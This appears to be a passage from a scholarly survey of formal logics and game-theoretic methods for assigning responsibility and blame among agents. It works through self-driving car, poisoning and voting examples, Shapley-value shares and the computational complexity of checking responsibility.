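Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intention out of their definitions. They write that President Truman was partly responsible, and partly to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly also depends on his alternatives and their likely results. They saw their definitions as an aid to moral judgement, which would have to take other factors into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner extended the framework to include some of these.

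A harder gap concerns agents that did nothing. When a building hid Alice from blue, red could see her and could have sent a warning. An omission can be a cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense. For example, a doctor who forgets to treat a patient is a cause of the patient's still being ill the next day. But red's silence can be a cause only if the modeller included a variable for the warning, and the same applies to the camera on the building and to every other car within range. Halpern discusses this problem using the example of a hospital with a hundred doctors, none of whom treated the patient, and uses normality to single out the patient's own doctor. No agent was assigned to protect Alice, so to find out who could have protected her, one has to start from what each agent had the power to do, alone or with others.

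## Responsibility as the power to bring about or prevent an outcome

A power-based account of responsibility starts from a record of what every agent could do at every moment. The modeller still has to list "send a warning" among red's actions, but does not have to decide in advance whose omissions count.

### Concurrent games and what groups can enforce

The standard tool for this is the concurrent game. It has a set of states, which are the possible situations, and a list of the actions available to each agent in each state. In each round, all agents choose their actions at once. These choices form a joint action, and a transition function determines which state follows. A strategy specifies an agent's action in each situation the agent can distinguish.

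Yazdanpanah and colleagues model the junction with five states:

| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | Neither car has gone | Both go: q1. Only red goes: q2. Only blue goes: q3. Both stop: q0 again |
| q1 | The cars have crashed | – |
| q2 | Red has crossed, blue has not | Blue goes: q4. Blue stops: q2 again |
| q3 | Blue has crossed, red has not | Red goes: q4. Red stops: q3 again |
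| q4 | Both have crossed safely | – |

Logicians describe such games in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. Its central formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, means that the coalition C has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. A coalition is any group of agents, possibly just one, considered as acting together. The formula φ describes what happens over time: ○p means that p holds in the next state, □p that p always holds, and p U q that q eventually holds and p holds until then.

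In state q0, only the pair can guarantee that both cars will get across. Once red has crossed and the game is in q2, blue can guarantee its own crossing by itself, so forward-looking responsibility for safe passage shifts from the pair to blue.

To judge who is responsible for a crash, we work back from q1 to q0. In q0, either car can prevent the crash by stopping, so ⟨⟨blue⟩⟩□¬crash and ⟨⟨red⟩⟩□¬crash are both true. Both cars are therefore backward-looking responsible.

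### What the cars can see

So far the cars have known which state they were in. In the full model, blue cannot tell q0 from q2, because it does not know whether red has already gone, and red cannot tell q0 from q3. The model allows only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart, so blue cannot follow the rule "stop in q0, go in q2".

Each car can still follow the uniform strategy of stopping in both of the states it cannot tell apart, so Yazdanpanah and colleagues count both cars as blameworthy. But a car that follows this strategy never crosses the junction. In this model, the blue car is to blame for the crash because it could have stayed there for ever, which is hardly the "reasonable opportunity to do otherwise" that Braham and van Hees required.

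Safe passage is harder to guarantee if the cars have no memory, so that each acts only on what it sees now. If blue's rule is to go and red's is to stop, blue crosses but red then waits forever, because it sees the same thing in q3 as in q0. If the rules are swapped, blue waits forever instead. If both go, they crash, and if both stop, neither moves. Safe passage is therefore possible, but the cars cannot guarantee it even together. With a clock they could, since red could stop in the first round and go in the second. Whether the pair is responsible for getting both cars across can therefore depend on a minor modelling choice, such as whether the cars have a clock.

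*Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) describes a driver who has a safe move but cannot tell which one it is. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it nears an intersection where it should give way to her car. The truck flashes its lights and broadcasts its speed by radio, but her car has no receiver. She knows that she can avoid a collision by slowing down if the truck is fast or by accelerating if it is slow, but she does not know its speed. The truck is slow, so when she slows down, they collide.

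The driver had an action that would have prevented the collision. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, however, a coalition is to blame for φ only if φ is true and some joint action of the coalition would have prevented φ in every starting situation that the coalition could not rule out. No single action works for both truck speeds, so she is not to blame. A self-driving car with a radio receiver would be to blame, because it could learn from the signal which action works. The simpler logic in Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019) has no knowledge condition, so under it she would be to blame too. The stricter definition is surely better here. She would still be to blame under it if she could have stopped well short of the intersection, which is why the cars at the junction are not excused.

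Naumov and Tao's main result is a complete set of axioms for reasoning about blame and knowledge together. One axiom is that a coalition to blame for φ knew before it acted that it would be to blame if φ happened. Software could therefore, in principle, work out before acting which outcomes it would be to blame for. Another axiom is that if a coalition is to blame, so is every coalition that contains it. They defend this with a headline that blamed millennials for the decline of American cheese, which does not imply that every millennial dislikes it. That may be how people talk, but it does not help an investigator decide which agents to exclude.

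### The smallest group that could have prevented it

Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, started from a plain idea: a group is responsible for an outcome if it can avoid it. Their agents plan only one step ahead and have perfect information. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, drop both restrictions. They count a group as responsible for an outcome if

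1. the history of the game ended in that outcome;
2. at some state along the way, the group had a uniform strategy that would have ruled the outcome out from then on;
3. no smaller group within it ever had such a strategy.

In their example, four leaders, North, East, West and South, can each drop a pill into a king's wine. North's pill holds 1 gram of poison and East's holds 3 grams. West's holds 3 grams of an antidote and South's holds 5 grams. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 grams of either left over will kill the king. North and East act first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills, and the king dies from the 4 grams of antidote left over.

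No one person could have saved the king, but four groups could have. West and South could have saved him if West had dropped his pill and South had not. North and South could have done so by both holding back, and so could East and South. North, East and West could have done so if East had dropped his pill and the other two had not. North and West do not form a responsible group, because they did not know whether East's poison was in the cup. If it was not, South's antidote could have killed the king even if both had held back. South belongs to three of the four groups, which is a reason to give him a larger share of the responsibility.

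In the traveller's canteen example, the definition makes the two enemies responsible as a pair, since neither could have guaranteed the traveller's survival alone. Adding a variable for whether he died of thirst or of poison does not change this result, because it changes nobody's power. This is an advantage over the causal accounts, where the verdict on the poisoner depended on that variable. However, the definition cannot distinguish the man whose act killed the traveller from the man whose act did not.

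All these definitions rest on the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt named this "the principle of alternate possibilities" in order to attack it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that a man who shoots someone under the influence of medication is not responsible because he had no strategy to avoid it, which seems right. In a harder case, the man shoots because he wants to, but a device in his brain would have forced him to shoot if he had wavered. He also had no way to avoid the shooting, but few people would excuse him. Such devices are rare, but it is common for a backup system to step in in a similar way when a component does nothing.

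### Time, and what the others would have done

The order of moves can change who is responsible. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a prisoner called Beach goes free only if both a governor and a board support his release. If the governor decides last and refuses after the board has agreed, he is responsible for Beach staying in prison, because he could have prevented it. If he refuses first, he is not responsible, because the board might have refused as well. Assigning responsibility this way makes some sense as a record of who had the final say, but not as a measure of how badly the governor behaved, because he did the same thing in both cases.

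Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, work with a game tree, in which agents move one after another and chance may decide some of the moves. They define three kinds of responsibility, and in each case the coalition must be the smallest that meets the condition:

- forward responsibility: from the start, the coalition has a strategy that avoids the outcome however the game goes;
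- strategic backward responsibility: at some point in what actually happened, the coalition could still have made sure of avoiding the outcome, given what it knew then;
- causal backward responsibility: if everyone else's strategies and the chance events stay as they were, the coalition could have avoided the outcome by choosing differently.

In the example of the ten marksmen, only the full group of ten is forward responsible or strategically backward responsible for the prisoner's death, because no smaller group can be sure that it includes the man with the live rifle. That man is causally responsible on his own.

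In another of their cases, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 3 can see what the others have done. At the start, guards 1 and 3 can together guarantee that the prisoner lives, and so can guards 2 and 3. Guard 1 then loads his gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 fires. Guard 3 alone is strategically backward responsible, because the prisoner's life depended on him when his turn came. But if guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded his gun, guard 1 is causally responsible as well.

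This case also contradicts a theorem in the 2019 paper by Yazdanpanah and colleagues, which states that a group is backward responsible exactly when it was forward responsible at some state in the history. Guards 1 and 3 were forward responsible at the start, but the definition of backward responsibility excludes them as a pair because guard 3 later had the power by himself. The paper's formula for automatic checking compares groups only within a single state, so it counts the pair as backward responsible. Anyone who turns the paper into software has to choose between the definition and the formula. Baier and colleagues avoid the problem with a more careful theorem: a coalition is forward responsible if, for every possible way of reaching the outcome, it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition, and no smaller coalition does.

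Causal responsibility depends on what people would have done as well as what they did. In one example, three accident victims need first aid, and four bystanders arrive in turn, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the rest walk past. If each of the last three would have walked past whatever the others did, any two of them could together have saved the remaining victims, but none could have done so alone. If the fourth would have helped on seeing the third help, the third is causally responsible on his own.

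Baier and colleagues prove that their causal notion matches the but-for test when a causal model is translated into a game. They reject Halpern and Pearl's more elaborate test. When two children throw rocks and the first rock breaks the bottle, applying that test singles out the first child by assuming that the second child's rock misses, but nobody chooses how a rock flies. They compare the children to two assassins who fire at the same moment, and argue that both are responsible whichever bullet arrives first. The assassin example is persuasive mainly because both assassins meant to kill. Blue and green have the same kind of power over the outcome as the assassins, but it is much less obvious that blue should answer for Alice's injuries.

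These definitions also differ on what a group knows. In the 2019 paper, each member acts only on what that member can see. Naumov and Tao, and Baier and colleagues, treat a coalition as if its members had pooled their information. At the junction, pooling restores the pair's power over safe passage, even without a clock, because blue always knows whether blue has crossed, red always knows whether red has, and together they can identify every state.

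### Doing, allowing and contributing

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, assess each agent separately, and define three ways in which it can be responsible for an outcome that occurred:

- active responsibility: the agent's actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable;
- passive responsibility: given what the others did, the agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently;
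- contributive responsibility: the agent belongs to some coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the coalition's other members would not have guaranteed it.

When the blue and red cars crash, each is passively responsible because it could have prevented the crash by waiting. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could also have prevented it. If both cars wait for the whole game, each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

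Parker and colleagues adapt the notion of contributive responsibility from Braham and van Hees to deal with a case in which three men push a car off a cliff and it takes at least two to move it. No man is actively responsible, because his push alone would have achieved nothing. No man is passively responsible either, because the other two would have pushed the car over without him. But all three are contributively responsible, because each belongs to a pair that was enough to move the car, and neither man in the pair would have been enough alone. This is in effect the NESS test applied to agents' choices. They prove that every avoidable outcome has at least one contributively responsible agent.

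Parker and colleagues also define versions of these notions that require knowledge. The requirement changes only active responsibility, for which the agent's actions must have guaranteed the outcome in every starting situation it considered possible. It doesn't affect the other two because agents in the model regard every plan of the others as possible, and so have already considered whatever outcome occurs. By this standard, the driver who slowed down in front of the truck knowingly allowed the collision. Parker and colleagues would rather require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model has no probabilities. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a logic that combines probability with power, time and knowledge.

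### Excuses, and outcomes spread over time

An agent can easily incur passive responsibility, since in hindsight there is often a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) imagine an accuser who points to such a strategy. The agent has an excuse unless that strategy would have done at least as well as its own whatever the others had done. In game-theoretic terms, the accuser's strategy must weakly dominate the agent's to rule out the excuse.

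If we treat the truck as another agent, the driver has an excuse, because accelerating would have been worse if the truck had been fast. The blue car has no excuse for the crash, because stopping avoids a crash whatever red does. But this holds only if avoiding a crash is all that matters. If getting across also has some value, though far less than safety, then in a single round going is better than stopping when red stops, so stopping no longer dominates and blue has an excuse. The dominance test is too lenient here because it depends only on whether a choice could have turned out better, not on how much worse it could have turned out. Parker and colleagues also use a measure of regret, which compares the result of a choice with the best result the agent could have achieved.

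Many outcomes that matter for a car or a robot concern a whole course of events, such as "the cars never collide" or "blue eventually crosses". Both papers by Parker and colleagues express these outcomes in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which applies "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to histories that end.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to a robot that looks after a plant. The plant should get water exactly once. The robot can water it in the morning, in the evening, both times or never, and it may also rain. Suppose the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, because if it had done nothing, the plant would have got water only once, from the rain. But on a dry day, doing nothing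 would have left the plant without water. No other strategy dominates the robot's, so its passive responsibility is not what De Giacomo and colleagues call "inexcusable".

When agents can react to one another, passive responsibility also depends on how they would have reacted to actions that nobody took. To say that blue could have avoided the crash by waiting a moment, we must know what red would have done while blue waited. Parker and colleagues admit that knowing everyone's strategy is a very strong requirement, particularly when some of the agents are people. De Giacomo and colleagues let the judge work from the recorded history alone. An agent then counts as responsible if at least one strategy of its environment both fits the record and would make the agent responsible, which favours the accuser. The 2019 paper suggests, as future work, a "cautious" judge who holds a group responsible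 only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence. The two standards differ much as suspicion differs from proof, and a court would need to know which one a piece of software had applied.

### Knowing and intending

"Stit" logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", start from the act itself. The formula [a]φ means that agent a's present choice makes φ true, however the other agents choose. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for what the agent knows (K) and intends (I), and define six basic kinds of responsibility for φ:

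| | By contributing | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ | φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ |
| Informational | K[a]φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | I[a]φ | φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ |

For example, an agent is informationally responsible by contributing if it knew that it was making φ true. It is motivationally responsible by omission if φ is true and it intentionally refrained from preventing φ.

The formula for causal responsibility by omission requires that φ is true and that the agent did not see to it that φ was false. The second condition follows from the first, because nobody can have seen to the opposite of what happened. The formula therefore depends only on whether φ is true, and it makes every agent responsible for every truth, including that the sun rose. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) describes an omission more carefully, as letting something happen "while being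 able, to some extent, to prevent it", an ability that the formula does not require.

These logics need obligations to get from responsibility to blame. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen distinguish what an agent ought to do given the facts, given what it knows, and given how likely it thinks each possibility is. Given the facts, the driver facing the truck ought to have accelerated. Given only what she knew, neither action was better than the other, so she had no such duty. If she thought the truck was probably slow, she ought to have accelerated given that belief. Blame for failing in a duty is lowest if the agent neither knew nor intended that it was failing, higher if it intended the failure without knowing of it, higher again if it knew but did not intend it, and highest if it both knew and intended it.

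This account has the most complete vocabulary but is the hardest to apply to a machine, because someone has to specify what the software intends. Stit logics do have one formal advantage, since Naumov and Tao (2023) prove in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* that one can define "could have prevented it" in terms of "saw to it", but not the other way round.

### Verdicts at the cliff

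The case of the three men at the cliff is a convenient test because small changes to it make the definitions give different results. The last column lists the smallest groups that could have guaranteed that the car stayed put, which are the groups the 2019 definition picks out.

| Case | Active | Passive | Contributive | Smallest groups with the power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy car (needs two), all three push | nobody | nobody | all three | any two men |
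| Heavy car, two push | nobody | both pushers | both pushers | any two men |
| Light car (needs one), all three push | all three | nobody | all three | all three together |
| Light car, one pushes | the pusher | the pusher | the pusher | all three together |

Contributive responsibility gives the most natural answer in every row because it identifies the men who pushed. Nobody is passively responsible when more men push than the job needs, so a man could escape passive responsibility by recruiting another pusher. Active responsibility is a poor guide to teamwork because it applies to no one when the job needs more than one man. The last column is the same however many men push. When two men push a heavy car, it includes groups that contain the man who stood aside, since he and one of the pushers could together have guaranteed that the car stayed put. That information is useful for planning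 how to prevent accidents, but it would be unfair to fine him on that basis.

Alice's case has the same form as the light car with several pushers. If green and blue both go forward, either car's move is enough to ensure that she is hit, so each is actively and contributively responsible for the outcome "Alice is hit", and neither is passively responsible. For the outcome "green hits Alice", blue is not responsible. To tell the two cars apart, contributive responsibility needs someone to choose the right description of the outcome, just as the causal accounts needed someone to choose the right variables.

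### What a computer can check

Software has to apply these definitions if engineers or courts are to use them. One way to do this is model checking, which automatically tests whether a formal model has a stated property. To check a group under the 2019 definition, the software confirms that the outcome occurred. Then, for each earlier state, it tests whether the group could have avoided the outcome and whether it could still have done so with each member removed in turn. For a group of three agents and a history with ten earlier states, that is 1 + 10 × (1 + 3) = 41 tests, and the difficulty lies in carrying out each one.

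Computer scientists classify such problems by how the work grows with input size in the worst case. The relevant classes, from easiest to hardest, are polynomial time, which is usually manageable; NP; Δ₂ᵖ, which allows many calls to a solver for NP problems; Σ₂ᵖ, roughly a search within a search; PSPACE; and 2EXPTIME, where the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

| What the software checks | Difficulty | Size of what |
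|---|---|---|
| A coalition's responsibility, all three kinds (Baier and colleagues) | polynomial time | the whole game tree |
| Whether an individual has any responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | in NP | the whole game tree |
| A group's responsibility, given the history (Yazdanpanah and colleagues) | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | the list of states, the outcome and the history |
| Passive responsibility (Parker and colleagues) | NP-complete | a compact description of the actions |
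| Active responsibility (Parker and colleagues) | polynomial time with two calls to an NP solver | a compact description of the actions |
| Contributive responsibility (Parker and colleagues) | in Σ₂ᵖ | a compact description of the actions |
| Active or passive responsibility for strategies (De Giacomo and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete; 2EXPTIME-complete | the outcome formula; the description of the environment |
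| Inexcusable passive responsibility (De Giacomo and colleagues) | 2EXPTIME-complete | either of those two |

The polynomial-time result for coalitions takes as input the whole game tree, written out in full. Two cars with two actions each can play out 20 rounds in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, while a compact description of the same game might fit on a page. The result also relies on pooled knowledge, which lets Baier and colleagues treat a coalition as a single player that forgets nothing. Fast methods exist for two-player games of that kind, but this approach is unavailable for systems whose parts do not share what they know. In *STV*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019) present an experimental tool for checking what agents can achieve with limited information, and describe the problem as hard in practice as well as in theory.

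The notion that gives the best verdicts in the cliff example is also harder to check than passive responsibility. To find out whether someone contributed, software may have to test many coalitions, and their number doubles with each extra agent. This hardly matters for a crash between two cars, but it would matter at a junction with forty.

Passive responsibility is the easiest of these notions to check with existing tools. An investigator can fix red's recorded moves and use an ordinary planning program to search for moves by blue that would have avoided the crash. If the program finds some, blue is passively responsible. Parker and colleagues outline how to write the problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning software, but leave a full implementation and tests on real planning problems to future work.

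## Dividing responsibility among the members of a group

If a program finds both cars passively responsible for a crash, whether individually or as a pair, their insurers still have to work out how to split the bill. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows how far group and individual blame can differ. In one example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each man thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. The group is clearly to blame, but by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, each man's blameworthiness is close to 0, because he believed, correctly, that his own catch would make no difference.

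The king's poisoned wine raises a similar problem. Four minimal groups could each have saved him, and South belongs to three of them, but listing these groups doesn't show how much more responsible South is than North, East or West.

### The Shapley value

Most proposals borrow a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. We first give every group J a value v(J), which is the amount of gain, cost or blame that the group accounts for. Then we let the agents join one at a time, credit each with the change in value when it joins, and average over all possible orders. For n agents, this gives

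share of i = Σ [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

where the sum covers every group J that does not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J join before i.

A group's value is 1 if it could have saved the king and 0 if not. South raises the value from 0 to 1 if he joins second or third. If he joins first, he has no partner yet, and if he joins last, the other three can already save the king without South. His share is therefore 1/2, and the others get 1/6 each.

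Friedenberg and Halpern justify the formula with a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985. Only the Shapley value meets three conditions:

- efficiency: the shares add up to the blame of the whole group;
- symmetry: names don't matter, so two agents who add the same amount to every group get the same share;
- strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share is at least as large in the first case.

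It follows that an agent who adds nothing to any group, called a null player, gets nothing.

These conditions are easy to accept for dividing money, but they are stronger claims when applied to responsibility. Efficiency rules out blame that belongs to a group but to none of its members. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that such blame exists, and compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency condition. He may be right about morality, but someone still has to pay for the damage, even where a court can make one defendant pay all of it at first.

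Whether symmetry is fair depends on what v measures. If v measures only power over a crash, a car with the right of way and a car that should have given way get equal shares when their brakes are equally good. Under strong monotonicity, an agent's share depends only on what that agent adds to each group, so a manufacturer cannot get a larger share because it is rich or because its cars have crashed before.

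### A crash in the snow

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the formula to games with chance events. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For the second car, that probability is 0.6.

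The value of a group is the probability of a crash if its members do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it:

| Group that keeps to its actual conduct | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | – | 1 |
| First car only | Second car brakes | 0.6 |
| Second car only | First car brakes | 0.2 |
| Nobody | Both cars brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

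If the first car joins first, it raises the probability by 0.48, from 0.12 to 0.6, and the second car then adds 0.4. If the second car joins first, it adds 0.08 and the first car then adds 0.8. Each car's share is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second.

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the "attributable value". They attribute the other 0.12 to no one, because the cars could have crashed with that probability even if both had tried to stop. The unattributed amount depends on who counts as an agent. If the model included a road authority that could have gritted the junction, part of the 0.12 would be the authority's.

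Mu and Najib build their account on the NESS test. When outcomes don't depend on chance, an agent gets a positive share of responsibility exactly when it is contributively responsible in the sense of Parker and colleagues. If three men push a heavy car off a cliff, each gets 1/3. If two push while the third stands aside, the two pushers get 1/2 each and the third gets 0. If green and blue both drive at Alice, each gets 1/2 for the outcome "Alice is hit", but green gets 1 and blue gets 0 for "green hits Alice".

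Describing an outcome more broadly can lower an agent's share of responsibility, even when the broader outcome is avoidable. Mu and Najib state as a theorem that this cannot happen, but the theorem is false. Suppose a car swerves left and is certain to hit a cyclist, and its only alternative was to swerve right, which would have hit a parked van with probability 0.9. The car's share for hitting the cyclist is 1 − 0 = 1, but its share for hitting something, which is a broader and still avoidable outcome, is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The lower share is reasonable, since the car would very probably have hit something anyway.

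### Better brakes, larger share

If the second car had perfect brakes and nothing else changed, its braking would always prevent the crash. The value of the first car alone would therefore fall from 0.6 to 0, and the value of the empty group from 0.12 to 0. The second car alone would still have a value of 0.2, and both cars together a value of 1. The first car's share would then be the average of 0 and 0.8, or 0.4, and the second car's share would be the average of 1 and 0.2, or 0.6.

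In general, if a car's own brakes fail with probability p and the other car's with probability q, its share of responsibility is (1 − p)(1 + q)/2. A car's share therefore rises as its own brakes become more reliable and falls as the other car's do. The first car's share drops from 0.64 to 0.4 even though it behaved exactly as before.

Mu and Najib find it reasonable to hold the more capable car more responsible, because it could have avoided the crash entirely. That is right if the aim is to judge the decision not to brake, just as we expect more of a lifeguard than of a bystander who can't swim. Under this method, a car that brakes also bears no responsibility, however bad its brakes are, so better brakes increase a car's share only when it fails to use them.

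The method has a weakness, however, when it is used to hold manufacturers or owners liable. If the second car has no working brakes, its share of the responsibility is 0. This is fair to its driving software, which had no alternative, but too lenient on an owner who skipped the service, because the model starts after the owner made that choice.

Suppose the second car's owner counts as a third agent and skipped a service that would have made the car's brakes perfect. The formula then gives 0.48 to the first car, 0.38 to the second car's software and 0.14 to the owner. This closes the loophole but creates two difficulties. First, the owner gets a share of the responsibility for the crash because of bad brakes that nobody applied. Second, the owner and the software get 0.6 if they count as one agent but only 0.52 between them if they count as two. A company could therefore reduce its share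 by listing its maintenance department and its software separately, so the parties would have to agree on the list of agents in advance, just as they would have to agree on the variables of a causal model.

### Blame for failing to coordinate

Mu and Najib do not account for how hard it would have been for the agents to act together. Friedenberg and Halpern make this central to their definition. They apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which reduces blame for actions that are harder to take, to each feasible way the group could have tried to coordinate, and the group's blame is the highest result. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is very hard and the group's blame is close to 0. If they could easily have fined anyone who overfished, the group's blame is close to 1, and each man's share is about 1/100 if they are all alike. This is barely more than the old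 definition gave him, but the hundred shares now add up to the group's blame.

In their worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and the first member votes no. She believes that each of the other six will vote yes with a probability of 60%, and that if n members campaign together, at a cost of 100 each, every member's probability rises by 5n percentage points. A campaign by all seven would cost 700 and raise the probability to 95%, increasing the bill's chance of passing by 0.453. The published results imply a scale on which an extra cost of 5,000 would reduce blame to zero, so the group's blame is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 ≈ 0.390.

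The first member's share is 0.073, given that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000. A colleague with the same beliefs who could have changed her vote for 500 has a share of 0.120. A member who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

Each of these numbers is based on that member's own beliefs. Someone who voted no and thought the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes gets 0.125, because she had more reason to campaign. The sum of shares based on different beliefs has no meaning, so efficiency holds only when all the shares are based on the same beliefs. To divide a real bill, someone would have to choose a single set of beliefs, perhaps those a reasonable person would have had. Friedenberg and Halpern allow this but do not say which set to choose.

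### Shares of power

Baier and colleagues also use the Shapley value, but they give a group a value of 1 if it contains a coalition that is responsible in one of their three senses, and 0 otherwise. In the three-guard example, two pairs could guarantee at the start that the prisoner would live, and guard 3 belongs to both. The forward-looking shares are therefore 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. A version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives each guard 1/2, because it depends only on the size of the smallest responsible coalition that includes the guard, not on how many such coalitions there are.

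Elections show the same contrast. If B beats A by seven votes to four, any two of B's voters could have reversed the result, so each of the seven has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their Shapley shares for A's defeat must be 1/7 each. Baier and colleagues give 1/4, but this is a mistake because seven shares of 1/4 add up to more than 1. They intend the shares only for comparing agents within one game.

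All-or-nothing values work badly in the snow example. The cars may crash even if both brake, so no group can guarantee safety. Both cars therefore get a forward-looking share of 0. With perfect brakes, the second car can guarantee safety alone and gets 1, while the first car still gets 0. Mu and Najib's method gives 0.64 and 0.24 in the first case and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Probabilities are clearly better here, because a car that could have removed 80% of the risk should not count as powerless.

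### Scoring one decision at a time

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) works in the opposite direction, giving each decision that led to the outcome a score between 0 and 1 and then combining these into a single score for the group.

They consider several ways to score a decision, including "risk" and "negligence". For example, a car that encounters a deer can swerve, which avoids a crash with probability 0.3, or drive straight on, which causes a crash only if the deer stays where it is. The risk score is the most by which a choice might turn out worse than the best alternative in the same circumstances. If the deer stays, driving on is certain to cause a crash, while swerving causes one with probability 0.7, so driving on scores 0.3. If the deer moves away, driving on is safe but swerving still causes a crash with probability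 0.7, so swerving scores 0.7. The negligence score subtracts the lowest available risk score, because every choice carries at least that much risk. Driving on then scores 0 and swerving scores 0.4.

Hiller and colleagues favour the formula 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)… for combining the scores r₁, r₂ and so on. If an operator twice ignores a machine's warning and each decision scores 0.9, the total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and repairing the machine afterwards doesn't reduce it. They prove that only this formula meets four conditions: each score has a linear effect on the total, it doesn't matter who decided or when, a score of 0 changes nothing, and a score of 1 makes the total 1. The formula doesn't help to split a bill, because the individual scores needn't add up to the total. Two decisions that score 0.5 each give the group 0.75, not 1. It suits an investigator who wants to know how responsible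 a chosen group was.

Their main result is that some reasonable demands on a score conflict. Two cars drive towards each other on a two-lane street, and they pass safely only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. The second car cannot tell which way the first is going. We might want three things from a score:

1. The same action gets the same score in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
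2. An action scores 0 if it makes a good outcome certain where every alternative makes a bad one certain.
3. An action scores 1 if it makes a bad outcome certain where every alternative makes a good one certain.

The second car should score 0 for going right if the first car goes right, and 1 if the first goes left. But the second car can't tell these situations apart, so the two scores should also be equal. Whatever the second car does, the risk score gives it 1, which makes responsibility unavoidable, and the negligence score gives it 0, even if there is a crash.

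The Shapley value does not meet the first demand. After a crash, it assigns each car half the responsibility, because either could have prevented the crash by matching the other. If the cars happen to pass safely, it assigns them none. A car that makes the same choice with the same information can therefore bear half the responsibility or none, depending on luck.

### Blame over a sequence of decisions

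In many systems the harm is not one crash but poor performance over a long series of decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that pursue a common score. The amount to be blamed on someone is the difference between the best score the team could expect and the score it can expect from its actual policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They compare five methods:

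- marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs;
- the Shapley value averages what an agent adds over all orders of joining;
- the Banzhaf index gives every group equal weight in that average;
- "max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have gained;
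- "average participation", their own proposal, takes what each group could have gained, splits it equally among the members who matter, and averages over all groups.

Another condition is "performance monotonicity", which requires that an agent not get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's score, given what the others do. The Shapley value violates this condition. For example, two robots score 10 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left and 0 otherwise, and the first robot wrongly keeps left. If the second keeps right, the team scores 0 and the second robot's blame is 0.5. If it also keeps left, the team scores 1 but its blame rises to 4.5. Half of its blame depends on how well its choice would have worked with an ideal partner, so the method penalises it for adapting to a bad one. This is a serious fault in a system where software has to make up for human mistakes.

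Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing responsibility can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player condition and performance monotonicity together. Average participation keeps a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the set of agents who matter stays the same, but to do so it leaves some of the loss unassigned.

In their first simulation, two agents control one figure on a grid. One steers, and the other can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent decides when to override using a model of how the first behaves. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overriding agent receives the least blame when its model is accurate. This does not hold for the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, so using either would reward the agent for misjudging its partner.

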